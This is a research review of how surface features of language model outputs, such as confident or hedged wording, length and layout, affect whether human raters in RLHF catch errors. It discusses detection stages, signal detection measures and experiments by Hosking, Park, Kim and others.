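# Surface features that predict whether human raters catch errors in model outputs

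## What it means for a rater to catch an error

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hire people called raters to judge what the models write. Some ratings are used to train the next version of a model, and others to evaluate the current one. Both uses depend on raters noticing when an output is wrong, and often they don't. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) studied people who looked for flaws in summaries of short texts. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that those people missed over half of the critical errors in the model-written summaries, with no time limit.

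Which errors raters miss may depend partly on how the output looks. A surface feature, or cue, is a property that a reader can see without knowing whether the content is true, such as a confident tone, length, headings and bullet points, or citations. If raters missed errors at random, a developer could hire more of them and let the misses average out, but more raters won't help much if a confident tone makes most of them miss the same error.

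### The rating task

Early raters were mostly crowdworkers, people whom companies recruit online and pay by the task. According to OpenAI figures from 2022, cited by Casper and colleagues, roughly half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. The workforce now includes many specialists. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies and pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than US$4 million a day. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the workers.

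A rater typically sees a conversation with a model and two candidate answers, and picks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces an early interface of this kind from Anthropic. It calls the design of such interfaces "more of an art than a science" because few researchers have studied how small changes affect raters.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate the picks. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the standard form, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that a rater prefers the first of two answers is

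$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices that raters actually made. In the last step the developer uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

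That formula doesn't include whether the answer is true, so a rater who misses a false claim and picks the answer containing it leaves the same record as a rater who checked everything and found the answer sound. This happens in practice. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise other models' outputs, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

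Errors differ in what it takes to find them. A **false fact** is a claim that does not match the world. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), a chatbot told some participants that a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000. To catch the error, a reader has to know that the right year is 2009 or look it up. A **contradiction** is a clash between two parts of an output, or between the output and a document it should follow, and a careful reader can find it by comparing the two. A **faulty step** in a proof, calculation or argument does not follow from what came before. To find one, the rater has to redo the reasoning, and everything after the bad step may look fine.

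An **omission** leaves out something the answer needed. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a Python function that should open only files inside one safe folder. The function checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's name, so a file in another folder whose name begins the same way also passes. No line of the code looks wrong, so the rater has to think of the case the programmer forgot.

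### Preference, trust and detection

Experiments on raters and users measure at least three things that are easy to confuse. Preference is which of two answers a person picks. Trust is usually a number on a questionnaire. Detection is the only one of the three that directly measures whether raters catch errors. To test it, the experimenter shows an output with a known error and records whether the person flags it.

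Preference is a poor measure of whether a rater caught an error, because raters can see an error and still pick the answer that contains it if the alternative is worse or badly written. McAleese and colleagues tested critics on code with known bugs partly because style affects preference rates.

Trust can also change without a change in reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before. Conversely, *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work in which features of the task changed how much people relied on AI advice but not their reported trust.

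Many studies measure over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Because over-reliance is a behaviour, measuring it comes closer to measuring detection than a questionnaire does, but it still doesn't show whether someone found the error. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people can reject an answer without having found any particular error in it, and can also suspect an answer and use it anyway. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that most research on overseeing AI systems tests whether judges reject flawed solutions, and much less of it tests whether they reject them for the right reason. A rater who rejects a proof because the notation looks sloppy is credited with catching an error if the proof happens to be wrong somewhere else.

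Studies in this literature mostly examine reliance. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies and mark all of them as examining reliance, six as examining whether people verified the answer, and two as examining whether people were sceptical of it. So when a cue changes reliance, researchers can usually only guess which step it affected.

### Three stages of a catch

Breaking detection into steps makes the guess explicit. To catch an error a rater has to decide to check the relevant part of the output, find the error, and then report it:

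$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{check}) \times P(\text{find} \mid \text{check}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{find}).$$

"Check" here means any deliberate scrutiny, from rereading a sentence to running the code. Suppose a rater checks half of the flawed passages, finds the error in 80% of those, and reports 90% of the errors they find. The detection rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the rater found and reported every error in the passages they checked, the rate would rise only to 0.5, because half of the flawed passages would still go unchecked. If they instead checked every passage with their current skill, the rate would rise to 0.72.

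There is evidence of problems at each stage. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly, and logged which web pages they opened. Excluding other AI tools, 82 people checked websites for all six questions and 63 checked them for none. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no measurable effect on whether people opened such a site. People who already trusted chatbots more looked elsewhere much less.

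In the interviews and survey answers of *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. Surface features matter most for the selective group. One participant explained, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct". Someone who checks only the answers that look odd will miss errors in those that look normal.

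An interface can give raters a better cue to check an output than the output's appearance does. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw a display of the model's uncertainty about its output reported searching the internet on 51% of trials where the model was wrong and 40% of trials where it was right. There was no significant difference in the baseline condition.

People can check an answer and still miss the error. When the chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was wrong, people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not significantly more accurate. The design probably explains some of this. For each wrong answer, the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a participant who searched could easily land on a page that repeated the mistake. This made the test hard but not unrealistic, since models also pick up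 errors that are common on the web.

Reporting is the stage with the least evidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 77 people worked with a model whose responses included plausible misinformation injected by the researchers. Accepting the misinformation despite hesitating over it was one habit that distinguished the participants who over-relied on the model most. A rater might likewise notice something that seems wrong but not report it, because the text is worded more confidently than the rater feels or because the form only has room for an overall score.

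Each cue could affect more than one stage. Assertive wording might make a check seem unnecessary, or make a rater less willing to report a doubt. A longer answer gives raters more text to search, so length should mainly make errors harder to find, though it might also discourage raters from checking at all. Tidy layout could help a rater locate the claim that matters, or make the answer look already edited. Citations make checking easier for raters who open them, but raters who don't can end up accepting them in place of a check. Unfamiliar subject matter should most directly make errors harder to find, and should also reduce reporting if raters doubt their own judgement. These mechanisms are guesses, and a detection rate alone is not enough to distinguish them.

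### Telling errors apart versus flagging more

A detection rate has another weakness, which is that a rater can score 100% by flagging everything. The remedy is to include sound outputs and count false alarms, meaning flags on outputs that have no error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people picking out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates. It assumes that each output gives the rater some amount of evidence of error, that flawed outputs give more on average, and that the rater flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. With $H$ the detection rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

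$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between flawed and sound outputs as the rater perceives them, in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the rater's threshold for flagging an output, and a higher value means the rater is more reluctant to flag.

Suppose raters see 100 flawed and 100 sound answers in plain wording, and flag 70 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones. Then $d' = 0.52 + 0.84 \approx 1.37$. When they see comparable answers in assertive wording, they flag 56 and 11. Detection drops by 14 points, but $d' = 0.15 + 1.23 \approx 1.38$, practically the same as before. The raters distinguish flawed answers from sound ones as well as before, but they flag fewer of both, which raises $c$ from 0.16 to 0.54. The drop in detection alone therefore doesn't show that assertive wording hides errors. If false alarms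 had stayed at 20 while detection fell to 56, $d'$ would have dropped to about 0.99, a real loss of discernment.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Raters who have become reluctant to flag errors may need only an instruction to flag more freely, though this will produce more false alarms, whereas raters who can no longer tell errors from correct output need better tools or more knowledge. Several well-known interventions seem mostly to change how readily raters flag errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 400 participants worked on logic and estimation problems. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words and a format that left the answer implicit each reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model.

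Sensitivity does not map neatly onto the three stages, though, because $d'$ can fall when a rater skips checks, even if the rater's skill at finding errors is unchanged. This means that $d'$ and $c$ do not cleanly separate that skill from willingness to check and report. Suppose that a rater flags 80% of the flawed outputs they check and 20% of the sound ones, for a $d'$ of 1.68. If this rater checks only half of the outputs and accepts the rest, the overall rates are 40% and 10%, and $d'$ falls to 1.03. An experimenter who wants to know why $d'$ fell has to record whether raters checked each output, as Yazan and colleagues did with their page log.

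A rater can have high accuracy without catching any errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that if a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer unread is also right 90% of the time. They therefore score right and wrong answers separately and weight them equally.

### Why raters skip checks

Checking takes effort, and the rater bears the cost. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) puts this into a small model. Let $P_H$ be the chance that a person gets the answer right unaided, $P_{AI}$ the chance that the AI is right, $\lambda$ the cost of the effort, and $S$ what hangs on getting it right rather than wrong. A person who weighs these up accepts the AI's answer whenever

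$$P_{AI} > P_H - \lambda / S.$$

Suppose a correct answer is worth a dollar and the effort of working it out costs ten cents. A person who would be right 85% of the time can expect to net 75 cents by doing the work, but 80 cents by accepting the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time. Accepting is therefore the sensible choice, even for someone who knows both accuracies exactly, so in this model people can over-rely on AI without being gullible. The model fits raters well because, as Casper and colleagues note, many of them earn a fixed sum per example and so have a reason to cut corners.

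The best experimental support comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 people in all. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

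The researchers varied how hard it was to check an answer. When people saw only a suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in a medium maze (25 by 25 squares) than in an easy one (10 by 10). Highlighting the path on the maze made no clear difference in these two mazes, which people could solve or almost solve themselves, but it reduced over-reliance in the hard maze (50 by 50). Writing the same path out in words ("left, up, right, up") helped less than highlighting it, although the information was identical. When the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw that version, in an exploratory study, so the exact zero deserves little weight, but the result suggests that people seldom accept a wrong answer when the error is easy to see.

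In the fourth study, 114 participants earned a bonus of one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers in the 50-cent half. In the fifth study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes, as the cost account predicts.

Anybody who traces a path through a maze knows for certain whether it works, but a rater who reads a paragraph on contract law may spend the effort and learn nothing. The effort of checking also can't fully explain why people don't check. Yazan and colleagues put a search button right next to the chatbot and paid a small bonus per correct answer, yet nearly a third of their participants never opened an ordinary website. Giving raters more time isn't enough by itself either. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study had a median of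 five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example of code with inserted bugs. They could run the code and look things up, but they still caught far fewer of the bugs than the critic models did. Based on their reading of the reviews rather than a measurement, McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to short reviews, then to missing domain knowledge, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. In terms of the stages, the first looks like too little checking and the other two look like failures to find the error.

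### How experimenters know where the error is

To count the errors a rater catches, researchers must already know what is wrong and where. One way to know is to plant the errors. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. However, planted errors may not resemble the errors that models make on their own. The contractors also had access to a critic model and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs even subtler. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot, and more severe on average, than a second set of naturally occurring bugs.

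That second set has the opposite bias. It contained only real ChatGPT mistakes that a rater had already reported, so it left out every one that raters had missed. A detection rate from such a set will tend to be too high.

Expert labels avoid this filter because specialists mark what is wrong whether or not an ordinary rater noticed it. These labels are slow and expensive to produce, and experts can't always settle what is wrong. In FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues kept only 222 of 319 medical items and 120 of 192 sets of solutions about Lojban, a constructed language, as reliable. Dropping the doubtful cases makes the scoring cleaner but removes some of the cases raters would have found hardest.

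Answer keys are the cheapest option and suit questions with one short correct answer. They can become outdated, though. The correct answer to Yazan and colleagues' question about the country with the most forest per person changed soon after they finished collecting data. Keys also cover only the final answer. A solution can reach the right number through a faulty step and count as correct under the key, even though a rater who flags that step is right about the reasoning.

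Another advantage of planted errors is that the experimenter still has the original text. Some raters can see the flawed version and others the original, so topic and style can't explain a difference in how often the two groups flag the text. This works only if the original was correct. If it already contained an unnoticed error, the experimenter will record a false alarm when a rater finds it.

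## Assertive and hedged wording

Suppose a bridge opened in 1896 and a model gives the year as 1894. The model can state the wrong year flatly, call it certain, or write that the bridge "may have opened" then. The rater has the same date to look up in each case, so if raters flag the error less often when the wording is certain, the wording must be responsible. This comparison works only if the experimenter changes nothing else. The first direct test on raters changed more than the wording, so its striking results may not be due to wording alone.

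### Hidden instructions about tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions about style and then asked crowdworkers to look for errors in the outputs. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well. Another called for a cautious, uncertain answer, as if the topic were unfamiliar. A third called for simple words and a fourth for technical language, while a baseline had no style instruction. Under these conditions, five models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

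One group of crowdworkers marked whether each output contained each of seven kinds of error. A separate group scored overall quality, and another rated how assertive and complex the outputs were, which confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked. The workers looking for errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes, which left little time to look things up.

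The researchers also labelled 300 of the outputs themselves, to estimate how many errors were really there. These are the rates for factual errors, leaving out outputs in which the model refused the request:

| Hidden instruction | Flagged by crowdworkers | Flagged by the researchers | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
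| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate. This estimate of the detection rate generously assumes that every output the crowdworkers flagged had a real error, so the true rates are probably lower.

Hosking and colleagues report that crowdworkers flagged errors at a lower rate than the researchers did, by 5.4 percentage points for cautious outputs and 22.3 points for assertive ones. But the researchers also found more errors in the assertive outputs, which accounts for about 12 of the 17 points by which the gap widened. Only about 5 points come from crowdworkers flagging less. The gap would have grown even if crowdworkers had caught the same share of errors in both kinds of output, because the assertive ones contained more errors.

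The extra errors in assertive outputs can't explain why crowdworkers flagged fewer of them, though. Crowdworkers caught at most 21% of the errors in the baseline. If they had caught 21% in every condition, they would have flagged 2.6% of cautious outputs and 5.2% of assertive ones. Instead, they flagged 7.1% and 2.2%. So the confound exaggerates the effect but probably doesn't create it.

The difference could also easily be due to chance, since the researchers' percentages imply small counts of around 6 flawed outputs out of 48 for cautious wording and 14 out of 57 for assertive wording. The researchers also knew the hypothesis they were testing. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so their errors differed from those in assertive outputs and may have been easier to spot. Some of the flags on cautious outputs may have been false alarms from crowdworkers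 who took an unsure tone as a sign of error.

The same pattern appeared for outputs that misrepresented the text in the request. Crowdworkers flagged this error in 8.5% of cautious outputs and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers flagged it in 14.6% and 19.3%. Raters can find this error just by comparing the output with the request, so a lack of outside knowledge can't fully explain the pattern.

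Complex language had a much weaker effect. Crowdworkers flagged about as many factual errors in complex outputs as in simple ones, while the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones, so technical vocabulary didn't seem to hide factual errors. It may have hidden repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of complex outputs and crowdworkers in only 3.2%. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised errors less well as chatbot answers became more plausible and fluent, but plausibility depends partly on what an answer claims, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of style alone.

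### A bad impression can colour factual judgments

As an attention check in the same research, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly rated this answer below the other one in the pair more than 97% of the time. Being paired with the wrong request doesn't make an answer less accurate, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked the mismatched answers as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions.

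The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression early and let it influence the individual judgments. If so, assertive wording could reduce factual flags even if no rater reasons that a confident answer must be true. Raters would think the answer is good and so have less reason to look for mistakes.

The quality scores fit this account. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 across outputs, although better answers may also sound more assertive. Earlier in the research, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. People who first checked a list of errors gave quality scores that followed those errors more closely, so asking about errors first may make an overall score more informative.

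### Changing only the tone

Park, Deng and colleagues removed most of the confound in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, revised 2026) by keeping the content fixed. They used 400 everyday scenarios, each with a picture and a short description. For each scenario, GPT-4 wrote two reasoning chains (step-by-step explanations) about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, one ending in the verdict from the benchmark's answer key and one in the opposite verdict. The researchers checked all 800 clean chains and agreed on 96.6% of their judgments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87.

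They then damaged the clean chains in three ways. For omissions, they removed a step that the verdict depended on. For contradictions, they rewrote a step to conflict with an earlier one. For fabrications, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

GPT-4 then changed the tone by inserting words such as "definitely" and "clearly" in the confident versions, "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged versions, and "likely" and "suggests" in the neutral versions. The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens (word fragments) on average. Each of 800 US crowdworkers saw a single chain, so nobody could compare tones. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make such judgments without human review.

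Participants flagged 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral chains and 40.5% of confident chains. Agreement and trust barely changed. In the first version of the paper, average trust in chains with a correct verdict was 3.58 for neutral wording and 3.54 for confident wording. A researcher who measured only trust would have missed the effect of tone on flagging.

The effect is not large for a study of this size. If the tones were evenly split, about 267 people saw each one. In a simple comparison, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between neutral and confident about one time in eight, and as large as the one between hedged and confident about one time in fifty. Park and colleagues report that the effect of confident wording is significant in a statistical model that also accounts for the scenario, the error type and the verdict, which makes it more credible. The difference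 between hedged and neutral deserves no weight, because participants flagged neutral chains slightly more often than hedged ones in the first version of the paper and less often in the revision.

Participants flagged confident errors less often than hedged ones. This is surprising because adding "definitely" to a false claim makes it more wrong, while adding "possibly" arguably makes it not false at all, so a strict rater should flag confident errors more often.

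### Fewer catches or fewer flags?

The tone averages seem to include the clean chains, so they can't be detection rates. In the first version of the paper, the average flagging rate across the three tones is 35.3% for chains with correct verdicts. Participants flagged 4% of clean chains, 31% of omissions, 55% of contradictions and 51% of fabrications in that group, which also averages to 35.3%. Without the clean chains, the average would be 45.7%. The figures for incorrect verdicts match in the same way. The drop under confident wording therefore combines missed errors with avoided false alarms, and the paper's text doesn't give false alarms separately for each tone.

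How much does this matter? Suppose a quarter of the chains in each tone were clean, and that participants flagged 15.5% of clean chains in neutral wording, which is the overall rate. The neutral average of 47.0% then implies a detection rate of 57.5%. Two quite different changes would bring the average down to the 40.5% for confident wording:

| | Detection rate | False alarms | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
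|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 57.5% | 15.5% | 1.20 |
| Confident wording, if people tell errors apart less well | 48.8% | 15.5% | 0.99 |
| Confident wording, if people are only more reluctant to flag | 50.2% | 11.5% | 1.20 |

In both cases, participants catch seven to nine points fewer of the real errors. The only observable difference is four points in false alarms. With roughly 67 people seeing a clean chain in each tone, that is about ten false alarms against eight, so a breakdown by tone would not have settled the question either, though a much larger number of clean chains might.

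A loss of seven to nine points is bad for a developer who only wants errors caught, whatever its cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause.

### The kind of error matters more

Tone changed the flagging rate by at most ten percentage points, while error type changed it by about thirty. Participants flagged 39.4% of omissions, 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of fabrications, against 15.5% of clean chains, averaged over tones and verdicts. In the first version of the paper, which also breaks the tone effect down by error type, confident wording lowered detection of all three types, with the largest drop, up to ten points, for omissions. This makes sense if tone matters most when nothing else in the text alerts the reader, because an omission leaves no visible sign like the two clashing sentences of a contradiction. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have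 thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, so an unflagged omission isn't necessarily a failure of attention.

The verdict had a large effect too. When the chain reached the verdict that most people endorse, participants flagged 46% of flawed chains on average. When it reached the opposite verdict, they flagged 69%. But false alarms on clean chains rose from 4% to 27%, so sensitivity fell, from a $d'$ of about 1.64 to 1.12. People seem to have flagged the reasoning partly because they disliked where it ended up. (A participant who flags tidy reasoning towards a wrong conclusion has a case, since something in it presumably went wrong, so "false alarm" is a slightly harsh name here.)

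Park and colleagues also gave the chains to a vision-language model, a model that takes both pictures and text, and tried three ways of asking it to find errors. This table compares its results with those of the human participants:

| Checker | Clean chains flagged | Omissions | Contradictions | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Model, same question as people | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
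| Model, given definitions of the error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Model, directed to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When asked the same question as people, the model was worse at finding omissions. Giving it definitions of the three error types raised its detection rate for omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. Telling it to look for missing premises raised the rate to 90%, but the model then flagged half of the clean chains and caught fewer contradictions and fabrications. Its sensitivity to omissions dropped from 1.65 to 1.28.

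The absolute figures may overstate the model's performance, because the researchers used a model to screen the damaged chains and confirm that each contained the intended error. They may also be out of date, as stronger models have since appeared. The gain from a better question is the more useful finding. The human participants did not see those definitions, so it is unknown whether people would improve as much, but a list of error types is easy to add to a rating form.

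### Why people believe confident speakers

People tend to treat a speaker's confidence as evidence of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It usually works among people who know each other, because most people speak more firmly about things they know well, and someone who is often firmly wrong loses credibility, which discourages bluffing. But a language model's tone comes from its training, and it can state an invented date as firmly as a real one. Crowdworkers also rarely see enough of one model's answers marked right or wrong to learn how much to trust its tone.

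Small differences in phrasing can change how persuasive a hedge is. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) summarises marketing research by Oba and Berger, which found that hedges suggesting a high likelihood, such as "probably", persuade people more than "possibly" does, and that "I feel like" persuades more than "It feels like". Most experiments on raters treat all hedges as one category, so they average over phrases that people read quite differently.

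Readers also treat plain statements as confident. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people the openings of answers to questions about obscure capital cities, such as "I'm certain it's", without the answers themselves. Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on about 90% of both the openings that expressed certainty and the plain ones, such as "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Since models mostly write plain statements, their usual wording already gets about as much reliance as expressions of certainty, and adding "certainly" may not increase it much.

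*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that raters often prefer confident-sounding responses regardless of correctness. Zhou and colleagues found narrower evidence in four sets of human and synthetic preference data that developers had used to train a reward model. Words of certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and so were hedges (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, the chosen text was hedged 8% less often than it was strengthened, and 9% less often than it was plain. So raters in these data disliked hedging but showed no preference for emphatic certainty. The data don't show whether the hedged answers were worse in other ways, and a preference against hedging is different from missing an error.

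### Answers that admit uncertainty

If unhedged wording makes people accept answers too readily, a model could start its uncertain answers with a hedge. Kim and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 404 US crowdworkers, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI. The rest saw answers that were based on real chatbot responses but attributed to a fictional search engine. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw no hedges. A second group saw half of the answers begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and a third saw half begin with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong.

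People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often than people who saw no hedges (74.8% against 80.9%) and answered more accurately (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People who had no AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is less surprising given that the system was wrong half the time.

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated questions the system answered correctly from those it answered incorrectly. Counting disagreement with the system as flagging an error gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity, because the percentages are averages from a statistical model and people can reject an answer without finding an error in it.

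| Answers seen | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 |

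Within the first-person group, a hedge made people reject more of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones, and sensitivity hardly changed. Impersonal hedges lowered sensitivity. A randomly placed hedge therefore seems mostly to have made people more willing to disagree with that answer. Yet the first-person group did better than the group without hedges even on unhedged answers. Perhaps a few admissions of doubt reminded people that the system could be wrong, and they took more care throughout. This explanation is a guess from an unplanned analysis, but hedging only the first few answers would test it.

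Hedges seem to have prompted checking. People who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own internet search on 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. With impersonal hedges, people spent 2.23 minutes on a hedged question and 1.84 minutes on an unhedged one. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, the display reflected the model's actual uncertainty, and people searched more when the model was wrong. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, which can't direct people's effort toward wrong answers, so their experiment probably understates what well-placed hedges could do.

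The group shown first-person hedges was less willing to use the system in future than the group shown no hedges, scoring 2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale, although the groups' ratings of the system's ability and honesty did not differ significantly. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that, of the interventions tested, only highlighting uncertain words in an answer significantly lowered people's ratings of the model in every category compared with the unmodified version. A developer who follows user ratings would be inclined to remove the highlighting, whether or not it helped people avoid errors.

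### When confidence is a fair cue

These results may make people's judgment look worse than it is, because participants could have been applying a rule that serves them well elsewhere. If a model's confident answers are right more often than its hedged ones, a person with limited time should check the hedged ones first. In most of these experiments, researchers assigned wording without regard to accuracy. This was necessary to isolate the effect of wording, but it also removed any reason to rely on it.

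Zhou and colleagues found evidence that people can use tone well when it is informative. In each of 50 rounds, 25 participants saw an answer to a difficult question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on it. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. Right answers were worded with certainty and wrong ones were hedged, and participants learned the outcome after each round. They made the best choice 97% of the time, and after 20 rounds they relied on 99% of confident answers and about 1% of hedged ones. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones. Unlike these participants, raters seldom learn whether they were right, and they don't always benefit when hedges track accuracy, as a later section describes.

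The wording of actual models was a much less reliable guide. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and found that answers expressed with certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, where guessing would give 25%. Under the cost model from *When Thinking Pays Off*, with a dollar at stake and ten cents' worth of effort needed to work out the answer, a person should accept a confident answer if their own chance of being right is below 63%, and a hedged answer only if it is below 42%. Someone with an even chance of being right unaided should therefore accept confident answers and work out the hedged ones, while someone who would be right 70% of the time should ignore the tone and always do the work. The figures will differ for newer models, but whether to use the cue will still depend on how well it tracks accuracy and on what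 the reader could find out alone.

People also find it hard to stop trusting the cue after it has failed. In another version of the game, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds were worded with certainty, and participants relied on wrong confident answers 73% of the time in those rounds. In the remaining 30 rounds the wording was fully reliable, but participants made the best choice only 86% of the time, while a group that had instead seen five right answers with hedges recovered to 98%. Participants who had seen the overconfident errors also started relying on a few more of the hedged answers, even though hedges still appeared only on wrong answers.

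Following the tone of an answer is a poor way to rate it, even where it is sensible for a user who wants the best answer for the least effort. A developer pays raters for information that isn't already visible in the wording, and could count words like "certainly" and "perhaps" without them. Tone can also mislead about whole outputs even if it is accurate for single claims. In Hosking and colleagues' sample, the assertive outputs had about twice the rate of factual errors of the cautious ones, partly because they made more claims, so a rater who checked only the answers that sounded unsure would have been checking the ones with fewer errors.

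## Length and layout

The cautious outputs in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were also shorter, so part of the apparent effect of tone may have been an effect of length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied tone and length separately and found that both change how much people believe an answer. It is less clear whether length changes how many errors people catch.

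### Longer explanations make people more confident

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 US adults online. Each participant read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions with answers from GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

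In the main experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations in three lengths and three degrees of stated certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest gave no reasons, only a line such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones (a Bayes factor of 25), and more confident in answers with short explanations than in a line with no explanation (a Bayes factor of over 100). A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. A factor of 25 means the results are 25 times as likely if length affects confidence as if it doesn't.

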